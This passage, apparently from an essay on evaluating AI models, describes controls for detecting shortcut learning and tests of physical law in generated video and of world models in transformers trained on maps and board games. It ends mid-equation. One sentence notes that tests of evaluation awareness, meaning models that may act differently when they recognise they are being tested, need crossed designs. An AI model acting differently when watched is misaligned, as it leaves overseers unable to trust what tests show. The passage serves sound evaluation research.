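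Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then use them. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the models still failed 40% of the time when asked to write a new example and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. The reported failure rate for classifying examples is 0.55, but it is scaled so that guessing counts as 1, so about 27% of the answers were wrong. The main weakness is the lack of comparable scores for people. The researchers used only examples to argue that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make such mistakes, but many economics students can define a Nash equilibrium and then fail to construct a game that has one. The study also doesn't identify the shortcut, though an obvious candidate is that definitions appear often in training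 text.

A question that spread online in February 2026 has a clearer one. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. Most chatbots said to walk, although the car has to be there. A model that says "drive" may have noticed this, or it may just favour driving as the safe answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore paired each of 100 such questions with a nearly identical one in which the hidden constraint no longer applies. (If the errand is to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking is fine.) They score a model by its selectivity:

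S = P(choice the constraint demands | constraint applies) − P(same choice | constraint removed)

A model that always takes the cautious option gets every question right when the constraint applies, but has an S of 0. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the constraint applied, which put it first of ten models, but it also made the same choice in 18% of trials where the constraint had been removed. Its S of 0.82 put it fourth. An S of 0.82 means that a model mostly responds to the constraint, but its habit of caution makes it look somewhat better than it is. The human raters had an S of 0.87, which is slightly inflated because their ratings also determined which questions were kept. The models tested are no longer the newest.

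The shortcut is larger in tests of image understanding. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. The models described the missing images in confident detail, and on average kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the pictures. Some of that accuracy is luck, since one of the six test sets consists of yes-or-no questions. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on a large set of chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same set, still without the X-rays, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than ten points on average.

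### Whether shortcuts are as cheap for a generator

In most of these tests, the model only has to give a label or make a choice. A classifier can often label a cow correctly by detecting the grass around it, but a model that has to draw a cow must produce the animal too. This seems a good reason to expect generators to rely less on shortcuts, and some evidence supports that expectation.

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) used generators as classifiers. An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of a label y given a picture x. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the picture given the label, and picks the label for which p(x | y) × p(y) is highest. On a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds, where the background usually matches the bird, the ordinary classifier was right 32.2% of the time on the worst combination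 of bird and background, compared with 79.4% for the generative one. The generative classifier also did better than the ordinary one under changed conditions on the other four datasets, although one of the alternative methods came within half a point of it on photographs of faces.

The likely reason is the same as in the cow calculation. Once an ordinary classifier has found the shortcut, typical examples produce almost no loss, so it learns little more from them. A generator always has more of the picture to get right. Li, Kumar and Pathak confirmed this on a text dataset by measuring the training signal, which quickly faded for the classifier but not for the generator.

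The result doesn't carry over easily to chatbots. The same study trained a text model to predict each comment and then its label, which is close to how a language model answers a question. Its accuracy on the worst group was 35.4%, no better than an ordinary classifier's. Predicting the text *given* the label raised it to 61.4%, so learning to generate helped only when the model also classified by generating. In simulations, the generative method lost its advantage when the intended feature became less reliable. A generator also has to reproduce only what is visible in its examples. An image model has to represent a bird that appears in its pictures, but a video model may not need to represent gravity, which isn't visible in the same way.

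Models that predict the next token also have a shortcut that ordinary classifiers don't. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, call it the Clever Hans cheat. In their example, the model is given a star-shaped map with several paths leading out from the centre and must write out the path to a named end point. During training, the model sees the correct steps so far before it predicts the next one. After the first step, each point has only one onward connection, so the model can look up every later step without knowing where the path ends. Only the first step requires planning, and it gets too little training signal for the model to learn it. When the model has to generate the whole path itself, it tends to choose a wrong path and follow it without a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that even unlimited training data wouldn't remove this cheat.

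Something similar happens with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes training data with planted shortcuts, such as whether the answer appeared at an even or odd position in the written reasoning. When the shortcut no longer matched the correct answer in the test data, the models usually gave the answer the shortcut predicted. So a generator probably can't rely on one background feature as easily as a classifier can, but it can still rely heavily on patterns in its own context that are easy to continue.

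### Controls an assessor can run from outside

Four controls need only the model's inputs and outputs. The first checks for memorisation, since a model may have seen the answer in training. If the training data are public, the assessor can search them. Otherwise the assessor can use cases that appeared after training ended, as Mancoridis and colleagues did with poems from recent competitions, and see whether the score drops. A search can miss a paraphrase, and new cases may be harder than old ones for unrelated reasons. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), which tests whether models can work out names for unfamiliar functions in computer code, concedes that its authors wrote the new functions knowing what they hoped to find. They may have unintentionally made the names hard to guess. The paper recommends that someone who doesn't know the hypothesis write the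 test items.

Then the assessor can score a baseline that sees only surface features, such as BERT without an argument's claim or reason, or an image model without the image. Probes need a similar baseline. If the baseline does nearly as well as the full model, the test is poor evidence of anything deeper. But a high baseline score doesn't prove that the full model uses the shortcut, and a low score may only mean that the baseline was weak. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 generally did worse when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. The usual method of finding questions that don't need the image, which is to tell the model to guess, therefore misses some.

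Discarding every question that a baseline gets right can overcorrect. Asadi and colleagues removed all questions that any of three models had answered correctly without the picture. GPT-5.1's score with the pictures then fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on a microscopy test, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The procedure also removes questions that a model got right by luck and keeps those whose wording suggests a wrong answer, so the new score probably makes the model look worse than it is.

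A third control is to rewrite the surface and keep the content, which should leave the score unchanged. The assessor can also keep the surface and destroy the content, which should make the score collapse. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) did both with OLMo-2, an open language model, after training it on facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The 7-billion-parameter version completed 92% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern and 51% in a pattern borrowed from another subject. When the researchers replaced key words with their opposites but kept the pattern, the model still gave the original answer 90% of the time. Because they had built the link between pattern and subject into the training data, these figures show that a model can learn such a shortcut, but not how common it is. This control can also miss cues that survive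 rewriting. For example, if every correct answer is longer than the wrong ones, its paraphrase will probably be longer too.

The most informative control is to cross the two factors that normally occur together. Take an invented email filter that is supposed to recognise fraud from what the sender asks for. In the company's archive, fraudulent emails are usually badly spelled and genuine ones are usually well spelled. The assessor writes 100 emails of each of the four kinds:

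| Spelling | Request | Flagged as fraud | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Fraudulent | 95% | 95% |
| Good | Genuine | 5% | 95% |
| Bad | Genuine | 50% | 50% |
| Good | Fraudulent | 50% | 50% |

The filter scores 95% on emails whose format and content match, and 50% on emails where the assessor has deliberately mismatched them. If 95% of the emails in the archive match, an ordinary test gives 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 50, or about 93%, and nobody notices a problem.

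The 50% score on the crossed emails is evidence that the filter uses content, because a filter that used only spelling would score about 5%, close to BERT's score on McCoy's sentence pairs. The middle column makes it possible to vary one feature at a time. Changing the request from genuine to fraudulent without changing the spelling raises the share flagged by 45 points, and changing the spelling from good to bad without changing the request raises it by the same amount, so the filter responds equally to both. These averages don't show whether the filter weighs spelling against content in each email or judges some emails by spelling and others by content. Running the same emails several times would help if the filter's answers vary, because an email on which the two are evenly balanced should get different answers.

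Crossed designs are now fairly common. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition with 960 short logical arguments, spread evenly over the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. Tests of evaluation awareness need a crossed design too, since real tests usually also look like tests. When there are more than two possible answers, the assessor can also distinguish following the cue from other failures. For robots that take spoken or written instructions, *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) counts how often the robot attempts the task suggested by an irrelevant visual cue instead of the instructed task, so a robot that just drops things is not counted as following the cue.

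Crossing tests only the factor the assessor thought of. If the fraudulent emails in all four groups contain a web link and the genuine ones don't, the filter could score 95% in every row by detecting links. The crossed cases may also be so odd that even a system that does use the content gets them wrong, so it helps to have people do them as well. Once developers train on crossed cases, a good score on them is weaker evidence.

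## Checking whether output follows the rule when conditions change: physics in generated video

The crossed emails varied two features, each with two values. Physics allows a finer test, because a physical law gives a number for every condition. An assessor can request clips with weak, normal and strong gravity and measure how fast the object accelerates in each.

### Why a plausibility rating is a weak test

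Many evaluations of generated video rely on people or AI models to say whether a clip looks physically right. An object dropped from rest shows how much they can miss. In time t it falls a distance

h = ½gt²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. On Earth, a 2-metre drop takes √(2 × 2 / 9.81) ≈ 0.64 seconds. If the ball in a video takes 0.90 seconds, then g = 2h/t² = 4/0.81 ≈ 4.9 metres per second squared, which is half of Earth's gravity. At 24 frames per second, the ball lands about six frames late. It still speeds up steadily all the way down, so most viewers probably wouldn't notice.

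Ratings do catch cruder errors. In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) gave five models the first frame and a caption from real videos of clear physical events, and collected 12,718 generated clips. Two trained annotators checked each clip, and a third settled disagreements. They found at least one visible physical error in 83.3% of third-person clips and 93.5% of first-person clips. In one clip, a piece of ice grew as it melted. The third-person rates ranged from 73.8% for Kling 2.5 to 93.1% for Hailuo 2.3, and OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1 Fast were both at about 79%. Ordinary clips may have fewer errors, since these scenes were chosen for their physics. The annotators also checked no real clips for comparison. Still, an assessor can learn more from a clip that fails a plausibility check than from one that passes.

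AI judges are worse than people at recognizing unrealistic video. Zhang and colleagues showed untrained viewers a mix of real clips and generated clips with clear errors. For third-person clips, viewers called the real ones realistic 25 to 37 percentage points more often than the generated ones, depending on the video model. The best AI judge's gap was 19 points. For first-person clips, the gap was 48 to 62 points for people and about 10 for the best AI judge. Khanbayov and Kurban found a similar problem with one small AI judge, which gave 5 out of 5 to a clip whose motion had dissolved into noise and 1 out of 5 to a cleanly tracked fall.

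Comparing each frame with a correct video can also miss errors in motion. *RigidBench* (2026) compared eight models this way. Wan 2.2, an open model, produced the frames most similar to the reference by a standard measure. Two versions of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 produced the least similar frames, but their objects followed the reference paths most closely. A frame is mostly background, so a model can score well on similarity even when the one moving object goes to the wrong place.

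### Measuring gravity without a ruler or a clock

A better test is to time the fall. In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) gave six models a picture of a sports ball at a known height between 0.5 and 4 metres and asked for a video of it falling. They tracked the ball with software and calculated its acceleration as 2h/t², where h is the height and t is the fall time. The six models' averages were between 1.5 and 2.3 metres per second squared, close to the Moon's 1.6. Veo 3, the only closed model, had the highest average at 2.27. Stating the ball's height and size and the camera's position in the prompt didn't help much, and lowered Veo 3's average to 1.63.

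These figures are open to objection because a generated video has no known scale for distance or time. The ball may be smaller and closer to the ground than it appears, or the clip may be in slow motion. Playing a video at half speed doubles every fall time and cuts the measured gravity to a quarter. Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested the slow-motion explanation by estimating one speed correction per model from 30 clips and applying it to 45 others. Veo 3's average rose to 9.39, close to the real value of 9.8 m/s². But individual clips ranged from 1.26 to 29.11, a spread that uniform slow motion can't explain.

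Their better test uses two balls dropped together from different heights. Dividing h₁ = ½gt₁² by h₂ = ½gt₂² removes g and leaves

t₁/t₂ = √(h₁/h₂)

A ball dropped from 4 metres should take twice as long to land as one dropped from 1 metre. On Earth the times are 0.90 and 0.45 seconds, and on the Moon about 2.24 and 1.12. If every length in the clip is wrong by the same factor, or every time is, the ratio of the heights and the ratio of the times stay the same. The test therefore works without knowing the scale of the scene, the camera's focal length, the playback speed or the strength of gravity. It requires a still camera, balls at the same distance from it, and a release from rest. It can't correct for anything that affects only one ball, such as a late release.

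The models failed this test too. The researchers timed both balls over the same distance, the lower ball's full drop to the ground. The times should be equal. On average, Veo 3's upper ball took 6.7 frames longer, or about 0.28 seconds, while the upper ball in clips from the smaller version of Wan 2.2 was 4.2 frames faster. Individual clips varied widely in both directions. So two identical balls in one clip often fell at different rates, which no choice of units can explain. *Principia* (2026), from the same team, extends the idea to more than 500 real scenes with paired objects, covering eight kinds of Newtonian motion.

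The two-ball test checks only the form of the law. A model that produced lunar gravity in every clip would pass, and so would one that produced Earth's gravity even when the user asked for the Moon's. To find out whether a model can vary the strength of gravity, an assessor has to ask for different strengths.

### The parameter sweep

*PhysWeep*, by Khanbayov and Kurban, gives the clearest recipe for this:

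1. Choose a system governed by a known law with one adjustable quantity, such as a thrown ball and gravity. List values to request, some in range and some out of range.
2. Prepare a first frame, and a prompt that describes the requested condition, for example as gravity on the Moon or on Jupiter.
3. Generate a clip for every requested value with every one of several seeds, which fix the starting noise.
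4. Track the object, fit the law to its path and read off the value that fits best. Set aside clips that no value fits well, and report how many there are.
5. Plot the recovered values against the requested ones and compute the slope of the best straight line.

The slope is

β = Σ(requested − mean requested)(recovered − mean recovered) / Σ(requested − mean requested)²

The slope is 1 if each extra unit of requested gravity adds one unit to the recovered value, and 0 if the request makes no difference. A slope of 1 isn't quite enough for a pass, since a model whose gravity was always 3 units too strong would also have it, so the assessor should check the size of the errors as well. Running the procedure on simulated video with known physics is also important. Khanbayov and Kurban did so and got a slope of 1.0001, so the tracking software is unlikely to be the cause of a flat line for a generator.

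The tests covered three open models and six quantities, including gravity, friction and the bounciness of a ball. For the thrown ball, the slopes were −0.02 for LTX-Video, 0.07 for CogVideoX and −0.03 for DynamiCrafter, and the 95% intervals all excluded 1. LTX-Video mostly left the ball hanging near where it started, even when the prompt asked for a violent, Jupiter-like fall. CogVideoX produced convincing falls, but with the wrong strength of gravity. With one seed, the recovered gravity was about 11.4 for every in-range request from 5 to 15, varying by only 0.03, and with another seed it was about 7.1 throughout.

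The average of those two values is 9.25, so an assessor who averaged over seeds would conclude that CogVideoX has roughly Earth's gravity built in, although neither seed produced it. Across all of CogVideoX's measurable thrown-ball clips, the seed accounted for about 92% of the variation in recovered gravity. The seed was clearly the main influence in five of the eight combinations of model and quantity with enough usable clips to analyse, and the other three were unclear.

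The study has weaknesses. In ten of the 18 combinations of model and quantity, no clip showed motion that the law could fit, in some cases because the clips were too short. The three models were old by 2026, and the scenes were plain drawings of discs, unlike most of their training video. Only LTX-Video's slope was measured precisely enough to show that the request had practically no effect. The other two models may have responded weakly.

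The test is also hard to interpret because the request arrives as text. To pass, the model must connect the words to a strength of gravity as well as produce motion that matches it, and captions in training data seldom say how strong gravity is. A flat line shows that users can't control the physics by asking, which undermines a claim that the model is a controllable simulator. It is weaker evidence that the model represents nothing about gravity, particularly since probes can decode some physical quantities from video models' activations. Khanbayov and Kurban tried to avoid relying on text by giving DynamiCrafter a second frame from the middle of the fall, in which the object's height depended on gravity. The recovered gravity was then near zero whatever the true value, but this was only one model, and it had trouble with the scenes anyway.

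### Three ways to miss the requested value

Before *PhysWeep*, researchers mostly expected one of two failures when a request went out of range. The first is a return to a default, such as Earth's gravity. In general form it is

recovered = α × requested + (1 − α) × default

where α is 1 if the model follows the request and 0 if it always returns the default. The second is clamping, where the recovered value sticks at the nearest familiar one. Khanbayov and Kurban's seed-fixed values match neither, because both formulas make the result depend on the request alone.

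The table compares idealised versions, with familiar gravity running from 5 to 15. The two seeds have the values recovered from CogVideoX.

| Requested gravity | Follows the request | Returns to a default of 9.8 | Clamps at the nearest familiar value | Seed A | Seed B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 5 | 11.4 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 11.4 | 7.1 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11.4 | 7.1 |
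| 25 | 25 | 9.8 | 15 | 11.4 | 7.1 |

An assessor who used only seed A would probably report a default of 11.4, so a sweep needs several seeds for every request. The middle rows also matter because a model that clamps responds to the requested value within the familiar range. This is some evidence that it uses the information there, whereas values fixed by the seed give no such evidence.

They may still be a sensible result of training. In real footage, the apparent strength of gravity varies from clip to clip, because the scale is unknown and some clips are in slow motion. Training to match that footage would favour a model in which the random noise sets the strength of gravity for each clip, much as it sets the colour of a wall. On this reading, CogVideoX has learned to make falling things accelerate steadily, but hasn't learned to tie the rate to a description. This is speculative, though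 it fits both the smooth curves and the flat slopes.

The expectation of clamping comes largely from *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024). Kang, Yue and colleagues trained small video models from scratch on simulated balls and blocks, so they knew exactly which conditions were outside the range of the training data. Nobody outside the companies knows this for commercial models. Each model saw the first three frames of a clip and generated the rest. For a ball rolling at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an average speed error of 0.012 in range, barely above the 0.010 that came from the measuring software. Out of range, the error was 0.427. More data and larger models reduced the in-range error but didn't reliably reduce the out-of-range error.

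Kang and colleagues then examined the incorrect videos. They trained a model on balls with speeds between 2.5 and 4.0 and gave it slower ones. After the first three frames, the slow balls sped up towards the speeds in the training data. When the training data also included mirror images of the videos, some slow balls turned round and rolled backwards. Copying the most similar training video would produce this reversal, whereas a rule that only limited speed would not. In another experiment, the training videos showed only red balls and blue squares. Given a blue ball, the model turned it into a square, and it made the corresponding change in all 1,400 test cases, so similarity in colour apparently affected its output more than similarity in shape.

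The models in these experiments had at most 456 million parameters, and their training videos covered a narrow range of conditions. The results therefore don't show that video models in general can't learn physical laws, although they are often taken to. When Kang and colleagues left a gap in the middle of the training speeds, the models filled in a small gap mostly correctly but did poorly on a wide one. A commercial model trains on a far wider range of motion, so many requests that seem unusual may fall in small gaps in its training data. For example, footage of lunar gravity is probably rare in that data, but footage of things moving slowly is common.

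### Outcomes that should flip

A single falling ball is a narrow test. In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 kinds of everyday interaction, such as a sliding book that hits a can or a row of dominoes, and varied gravity, friction and initial speed. They gave ten models the first frame and a written description of each of 100 cases, using four styles of prompt, to produce 4,000 clips.

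No simple formula gives the gravity in such a scene, so Li and colleagues reran the simulator with many different values for gravity and picked the one whose motion best matched the clip. They had to hold the other conditions fixed, because different causes can produce the same motion. For example, a block sliding to a stop on a flat surface slows down at a rate of μg, where μ measures friction and g is gravity. Half the gravity with twice the friction would look identical, so you can't work out gravity from the clip unless you already know the friction.

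For each scene, the researchers then used a rank correlation to compare the order of the requested gravities with the order of the recovered ones. The correlation is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. After a correction for what the measuring procedure would produce by itself, the ten models scored between −0.13 and +0.16. The realistic ceiling is +0.77, the score for physically correct simulated videos. MiniMax-H3 had the smallest error in gravity, but when a prompt specified the Moon's gravity, its clip matched a value of 11.8.

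Six of the ten models moved the objects no more than 11% of the correct distance. We can learn little about gravity from their near-zero correlations, because there was hardly any motion to measure. The result for MiniMax-H3 is more informative, because its objects moved about 80% of the correct distance and still didn't follow the request. All the clips used the same seed, so we can't tell whether the models have a general default or a value fixed by that seed. A "video" that just repeated the first frame scored better than every model on a standard measure of visual similarity, which is another reason to distrust visual similarity as evidence.

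Li and colleagues' second test scores only the outcome. They searched the simulations for tipping points, where a small change in one condition reverses the outcome. In one scene, a fast book knocks a can onto a shelf and a slightly slower book leaves it on the table. A model gets credit for the pair only if both clips end correctly. A model that always leaves the can on the table gets half of the single clips right but none of the pairs. Tossing a coin for each clip would get a quarter of the pairs right on average.

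MiniMax-H3 was right on 67% to 70% of single outcomes near the tipping points, depending on prompt style, but on only 19% to 23% of pairs. The larger version of Wan 2.2 had the best score on pairs, 42%. Even that score is inflated, because some prompts described the expected outcome as well as the conditions. With prompts that described only the conditions, no model got more than 12% of pairs right. Scores below what coin tossing would produce suggest that the models usually generated the same ending for both conditions.

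The outcome can also be correct when the measured gravity is wrong. Of 2,385 cases where the researchers could judge both, 929 had a large error in gravity but the correct outcome, and 48 had a small error but the wrong outcome. For example, a can may fall off a table under almost any gravity. So a correct outcome is weak evidence that the physics is right, unless the assessor has also checked a condition in which the outcome should be different.

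### Evidence in the models' favour

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, make the best case for optimism. They gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and an instruction for each of dozens of tasks it wasn't specifically trained to do, and report that it could do a wide range of them. A rock sank in 83% of its clips and a bottle cap floated in 58%. A mirrored ball rolling through a room reflected the scene correctly every time. Objects fell acceptably in half of the clips set on Earth and half of those set on the Moon. Each of these physics tasks had only 12 clips, and the researchers judged success by eye. Thozhiyoor and colleagues' measurements of Veo 3 suggest that a fall can look acceptable and still be several times too slow.

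Some of the other evidence was scored by software, which checked whether Veo 3 could draw a path through a small maze without crossing a wall. Veo 3 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 78% of mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier. Allowing ten attempts is generous, since a model with a 14% chance of solving any maze on each attempt would also score 78%. But the improvement is large, and it makes negative results from older models a poor guide to newer ones. Wiedemer and colleagues also argue that such scores are lower bounds, because a different prompt or first frame might bring out an ability that the test missed. This argument again relies on the distinction between competence and performance. It is reasonable for a task that the model sometimes completes, but it can't make output that stays the same as conditions vary count as evidence of success.

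Thozhiyoor and colleagues fine-tuned Wan 2.2 by adding a small set of trainable weights and training them on just 100 clips of single falling balls. Average gravitational acceleration in the generated videos rose from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s², about 65% of Earth's. The gap between two balls dropped together shrank from 4.2 frames to about 1, although the training clips never showed two balls. The motion of blocks sliding down slopes also improved. The researchers suggest that the model already had the relevant knowledge, but that this knowledge had too little influence on its output.

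The improvement on new scenes supports that suggestion, and 100 clips seem too few to teach mechanics from scratch. But every training clip showed Earth's gravity, so the extra weights may only have moved the model's typical acceleration closer to Earth's. The output might still not change across a sweep of conditions.

Training on varied gravity is a better test. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Wan 2.2 model on simulated videos with different gravities, frictions and speeds, and added a component that passes the requested numbers to the model more directly. On four kinds of interaction left out of training, the error in gravity fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%, depending on the version, and the error in initial speed from 93% to about 15%. These interactions used familiar objects and familiar ranges of values, so the result doesn't show that the model can go beyond them. The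 scores on pairs improved less consistently, and one version got worse with one style of prompt. *PhysEditWorld* (2026) describes a similar change in a single example. Wan 2.2 produced almost no acceleration at any requested gravity before fine-tuning, but afterward acceleration increased with the requested gravity.

Kang and colleagues also found that variety in the training data helped. They trained models on scenes that each combined four of eight kinds of object, and tested them on combinations they hadn't seen. People judged 67% of the clips physically wrong when the training data covered six combinations, and 10% when it covered 60. The larger dataset also had ten times as many videos, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

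Together these results are strong evidence that this kind of model can learn to follow a physical condition, but they don't show that a given model had learned this before the extra training. If a company fine-tunes its model on simulations, an assessor should test the fine-tuned version, preferably with kinds of motion and values that weren't in the simulations.

### Which closed models researchers have tested

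Much of the strongest negative evidence comes from open models, which researchers can run cheaply and with any seed they like. The tests of closed models measured other things:

| Study | Closed models | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Thozhiyoor and colleagues | Veo 3 | Acceleration of one ball, relative timing of two |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sora 2, Veo 3.1 Fast, Kling 2.5, Hailuo 2.3 | Errors visible to people |
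| *RigidBench* | Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0, Seedance 2.0, Grok Imagine | How closely objects follow a reference path |
| *Principia* | Veo 3.1, Omni | Relations between two objects in one scene |

Neither *PhysWeep* nor *PhysResponse* included any of these models. *PhysEditWorld* shows clips from Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 in which almost nothing moves after a request for free fall, but these clips illustrate a single gravity rather than a sweep. The flat slopes and near-zero correlations therefore apply only to the open models that produced them. We can't infer from CogVideoX's seed-fixed gravity that Veo 3.1 or Seedance 2.0 has the same problem, or from better-looking clips that the problem has gone away.

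Outsiders could run a sweep on a closed model, since a sweep needs only prompts and finished clips, but the video model may not receive the prompts as written. Wiedemer and colleagues note that Google's interface for Veo uses a language model to rewrite prompts first. A request for lunar gravity might reach the video model as a request for a ball that drifts slowly down. If the clip shows a slow fall, the knowledge that gravity is weak on the Moon may have come from the language model. An assessor interested in the video model alone should switch off the rewriter if the company allows it, or otherwise make the claim about the whole system.

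## Checking whether the outputs describe one consistent world: maps, board games and orbits

A parameter sweep compares each output with a known law. An assessor can also compare a model's outputs with each other to see whether they could all belong to the same world. The two-ball clips were a small example, since two balls in one scene can't fall under different gravities. Maps and board games allow a stricter check, because the assessor knows every street and every rule.

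Checking one step at a time, the obvious method, can mislead because a model can get nearly every step right without keeping track of anything. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a modified Connect Four, where two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, although it stores nothing about the board.

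### When two histories lead to the same state

A finite automaton describes a world as a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each legal move. For example, suppose a town has four streets running north to south and four running east to west, which cross at 16 corners. A walker starts at the southwest corner and moves one block at a time. The corners are the states, and a move is illegal if it leaves the grid.

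"North, east" and "east, north" take the walker to the same corner, which I'll label A for short.

 

The walker must therefore be able to make the same moves after either route. The route "east, east, north" leads to a different corner, B, one block east of A. All four directions are legal from both corners, so checking only the next move can't show whether a model distinguishes them. But the walker can go "east, east" from A, while from B the second step leaves the grid.

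The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, generalizes this. It groups two histories together if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. If the number of groups is finite, the smallest automaton for that world has one state per group. A model with the right states must therefore allow the same continuations after any two histories that lead to the same state. For any two different states, it must allow at least one continuation from one that it doesn't allow from the other.

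Vafa and colleagues turned each requirement into a measure. For sequence compression, they pick a state, find two routes to it, and look for a continuation that the model allows after one route but not after the other. The pair scores 1 if they find none and 0 otherwise, and the compression score is the average over many pairs.

For sequence distinction, they pick two different states and work out the boundary between them. This is the set of continuations that are legal from the first state but become illegal from the second at the very last move. For A and B it includes "east, east" and "north, east, east". The model has a boundary of its own, made up of continuations that it allows after one route and rejects after the other. Two scores compare them:

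- distinction recall = the share of the true boundary that the model allows after the first route and rejects after the second
- distinction precision = the share of the model's boundary that really is legal from the first state and illegal from the second

A program that allows every move gets perfect compression but a recall of zero, while a model that reacts to irrelevant details of the route scores poorly on compression instead.

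Neural networks give almost every move some probability, so the researchers count a continuation as allowed only if each of its moves gets more than 1%. They sample 30 continuations for each pair of routes, which makes compression a very strict test. If the continuations averaged 40 moves, each pair would involve 1,200 moves, and a model that wrongly rejected about one move in 1,700, at random, would fail on half of all pairs.

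### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third from random walks. All three chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time on test rides, and the first found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. The other measures separated them:

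| Training rides | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid rides, no detours | Valid rides, 1% detours | Valid rides, 10% detours | Valid rides, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

For the detour columns, the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones and checked whether it still reached the destination legally. The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 turns. If the test rides were about that long, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would affect about a third of them. The share of valid rides fell by 30 points, so a single forced turn was apparently enough to make most of the affected rides invalid.

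The researchers also tried to draw the map that the rides implied. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could, adding a new street only when the model made an illegal turn. Even for the random-walk model, the map had streets labelled northwest that headed east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. A few random errors wouldn't explain this, because when the researchers mislabelled turns in correct rides at the same rate as the model's errors, the map came out much closer to the real one. But the map is drawn from the model's outputs and may look quite different from anything inside the network.

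### Othello and seating puzzles

The same measures separate two Othello models that both did well on next-move legality and on a probe for the board. *Emergent World Representations* trained one on championship games and the other on randomly generated legal games. The championship model had a compression score of 0.00 and a distinction recall of 0.27, compared with 0.98 and 1.00 for the other. When 10% of each model's moves were replaced with random legal ones, the championship model completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, while the other completed 97%.

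The championship model's low score may partly reflect accurate prediction of expert play. A good predictor should give a legal but terrible move a probability below 1%, which the measure counts as rejecting the move. The order of the opening moves may also reveal something about the players, which would justify different predictions for the same board. Neither point accounts for the detour result, because that test requires only legal moves.

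Vafa and colleagues also gave chatbots puzzles about three people in three seats. Here a state is the set of seating arrangements that fit the statements so far. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements left only one arrangement. Its compression score was only 0.21, because it often accepted a new statement after one series of statements but rejected it after another series that led to the same state. The best compression score among the eight models was 0.53. All eight are now old, but the test is easy to repeat on a new chatbot because it needs only prompts and answers.

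### Whether a model learns new tasks by the same states

These measures apply to a model as it stands, whereas *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model learns something new. Vafa and colleagues call their method an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read activations. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extrapolate in one way when the data would allow many.

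In the street grid, an assessor could label each corner "café" or "no café" at random, then fine-tune the model on a hundred routes, each paired with the label of the corner where it ends. If the model has learned to treat routes as leading to corners, it should give the same answer for any two routes to the same corner. The assessor repeats this with many random labellings and computes two scores, each scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One measures whether routes to the same corner get the same answer, and the other whether routes to different corners get different answers often enough.

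On Othello, a transformer that made legal moves 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 for same boards and 0.62 for different ones. It was more likely to give different boards the same answer if they had the same legal next moves. The model therefore seems to have grouped boards partly by their legal next moves, which is what next-move training rewards.

It is less clear that these scores predict how well a model will do on new tasks. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, which is better overall than the pretrained one. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned both on a larger dataset to predict whether black or white had more discs, the pretrained model was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. The researchers argue that better scores go with better transfer, and they report correlations of up to 0.97 without their signs. The correlations with accuracy are negative when calculated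 from the published figures. An untrained recurrent network had by far the best combined score but was worst or nearly worst at every new task.

### Orbits without gravity

The best-known result of the study concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of where planets would go next had an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which under Newton's law is

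F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

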